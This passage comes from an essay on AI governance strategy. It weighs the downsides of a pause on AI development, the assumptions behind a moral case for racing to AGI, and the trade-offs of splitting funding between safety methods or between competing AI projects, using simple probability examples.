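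A pause could also move AI work into secret or military programmes, where fewer outsiders can examine it. Under Plan A, countries would declare their computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. That could work between governments that accept inspections, but a domestic rule that exempts the military would still let AI work move into military programmes.

Enforcement might have to become more intrusive over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, inspectors would have to watch for clusters of chips 243 times smaller. The proposal therefore also restricts some research on algorithms, ideally narrowly. If the restriction has to be broad, a long pause would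 require control over science that many people would reasonably fear.

Badly designed rules might produce paperwork instead of safety, or mainly protect the companies that already lead. The AI Futures Project admits that poor risk assessments could crowd out better measures, which is one reason to begin with simple limits. The complaint about protecting leading companies is harder to answer. In both Gan's model and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the race is safer with fewer competitors, so a policy could both protect incumbents' profits and reduce the danger. Governments would then have to deal with the profits separately, for instance through taxes.

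An unsuccessful campaign for a pause can do harm, because if governments ignore the warnings and nothing terrible happens, people may stop listening. Waiting for clearer evidence would avoid this, but *An International Agreement* argues that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, and that a halt has to come before anyone trains the dangerous system. Campaigners can protect their credibility somewhat by stating probabilities instead of dates, since a 5 percent yearly risk, for example, means that most years will probably pass without a disaster.

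Campaigners may also convince governments that superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a moral case for racing has to assume three things: that AGI would give the winner a decisive advantage, that one country's victory would be much better for the world than another's, and that the other country is racing or likely to start. The last assumption is especially dangerous to get wrong, because a country that races may provoke a rival that would otherwise have stayed out.

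### Dividing effort between paths

When nobody knows which path is safer, putting some effort into each seems prudent. This is a good hedge if the paths can coexist and extra money spent on any one of them brings diminishing returns.

Suppose only one of two methods for controlling AI can work, and nobody knows which. Researchers would have an 80 percent chance of perfecting the method that can work if they spent their whole budget on it, and a 60 percent chance if they spent half. If they spend everything on one method, they have an even chance of picking the right one, so they succeed 40 percent of the time. If they split the budget equally, they succeed 60 percent of the time. But if half the budget gave them only a 30 percent chance, they would do better to fund only one method.

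Orders A and B are different because humanity can follow only one of them. Dividing effort between them leaves the choice to whichever project finishes first, which is no better than choosing at random and may also bring the result sooner. Suppose a fully funded project would take ten years on average, and a half-funded one would work at about 71 percent of the speed and so take about 14. If two half-funded projects have random and independent finishing times, with a constant chance of success each year, the first would finish after about seven years on average, three years sooner than the fully funded project. So the diminishing returns that make it worthwhile to fund two safety methods also make it faster to fund two racing projects. Dividing the effort would increase the danger if those three years would otherwise have gone into safety research.

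Many cases lie between these two. In Gan's racing model, a company a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, so arriving first helps but doesn't guarantee the prize. The longer people can still switch to a second path after the first technology arrives, the more useful that path is as a hedge.

A second path offers little protection if it fails for the same reasons as the first. Two AI systems built on the same design, for example, may share a hidden flaw. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that similar technologies also make premature deployment more likely when being first is an advantage. In other circumstances, firms may wait too long because each hopes to learn from its rivals' experiments.

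A government that wants to hedge can avoid most of these problems by funding work that is useful on every path, such as inspection technology and better computer security. Before funding a second AI project instead, it should ask whether the existing developers would respond by slowing down or speeding up.
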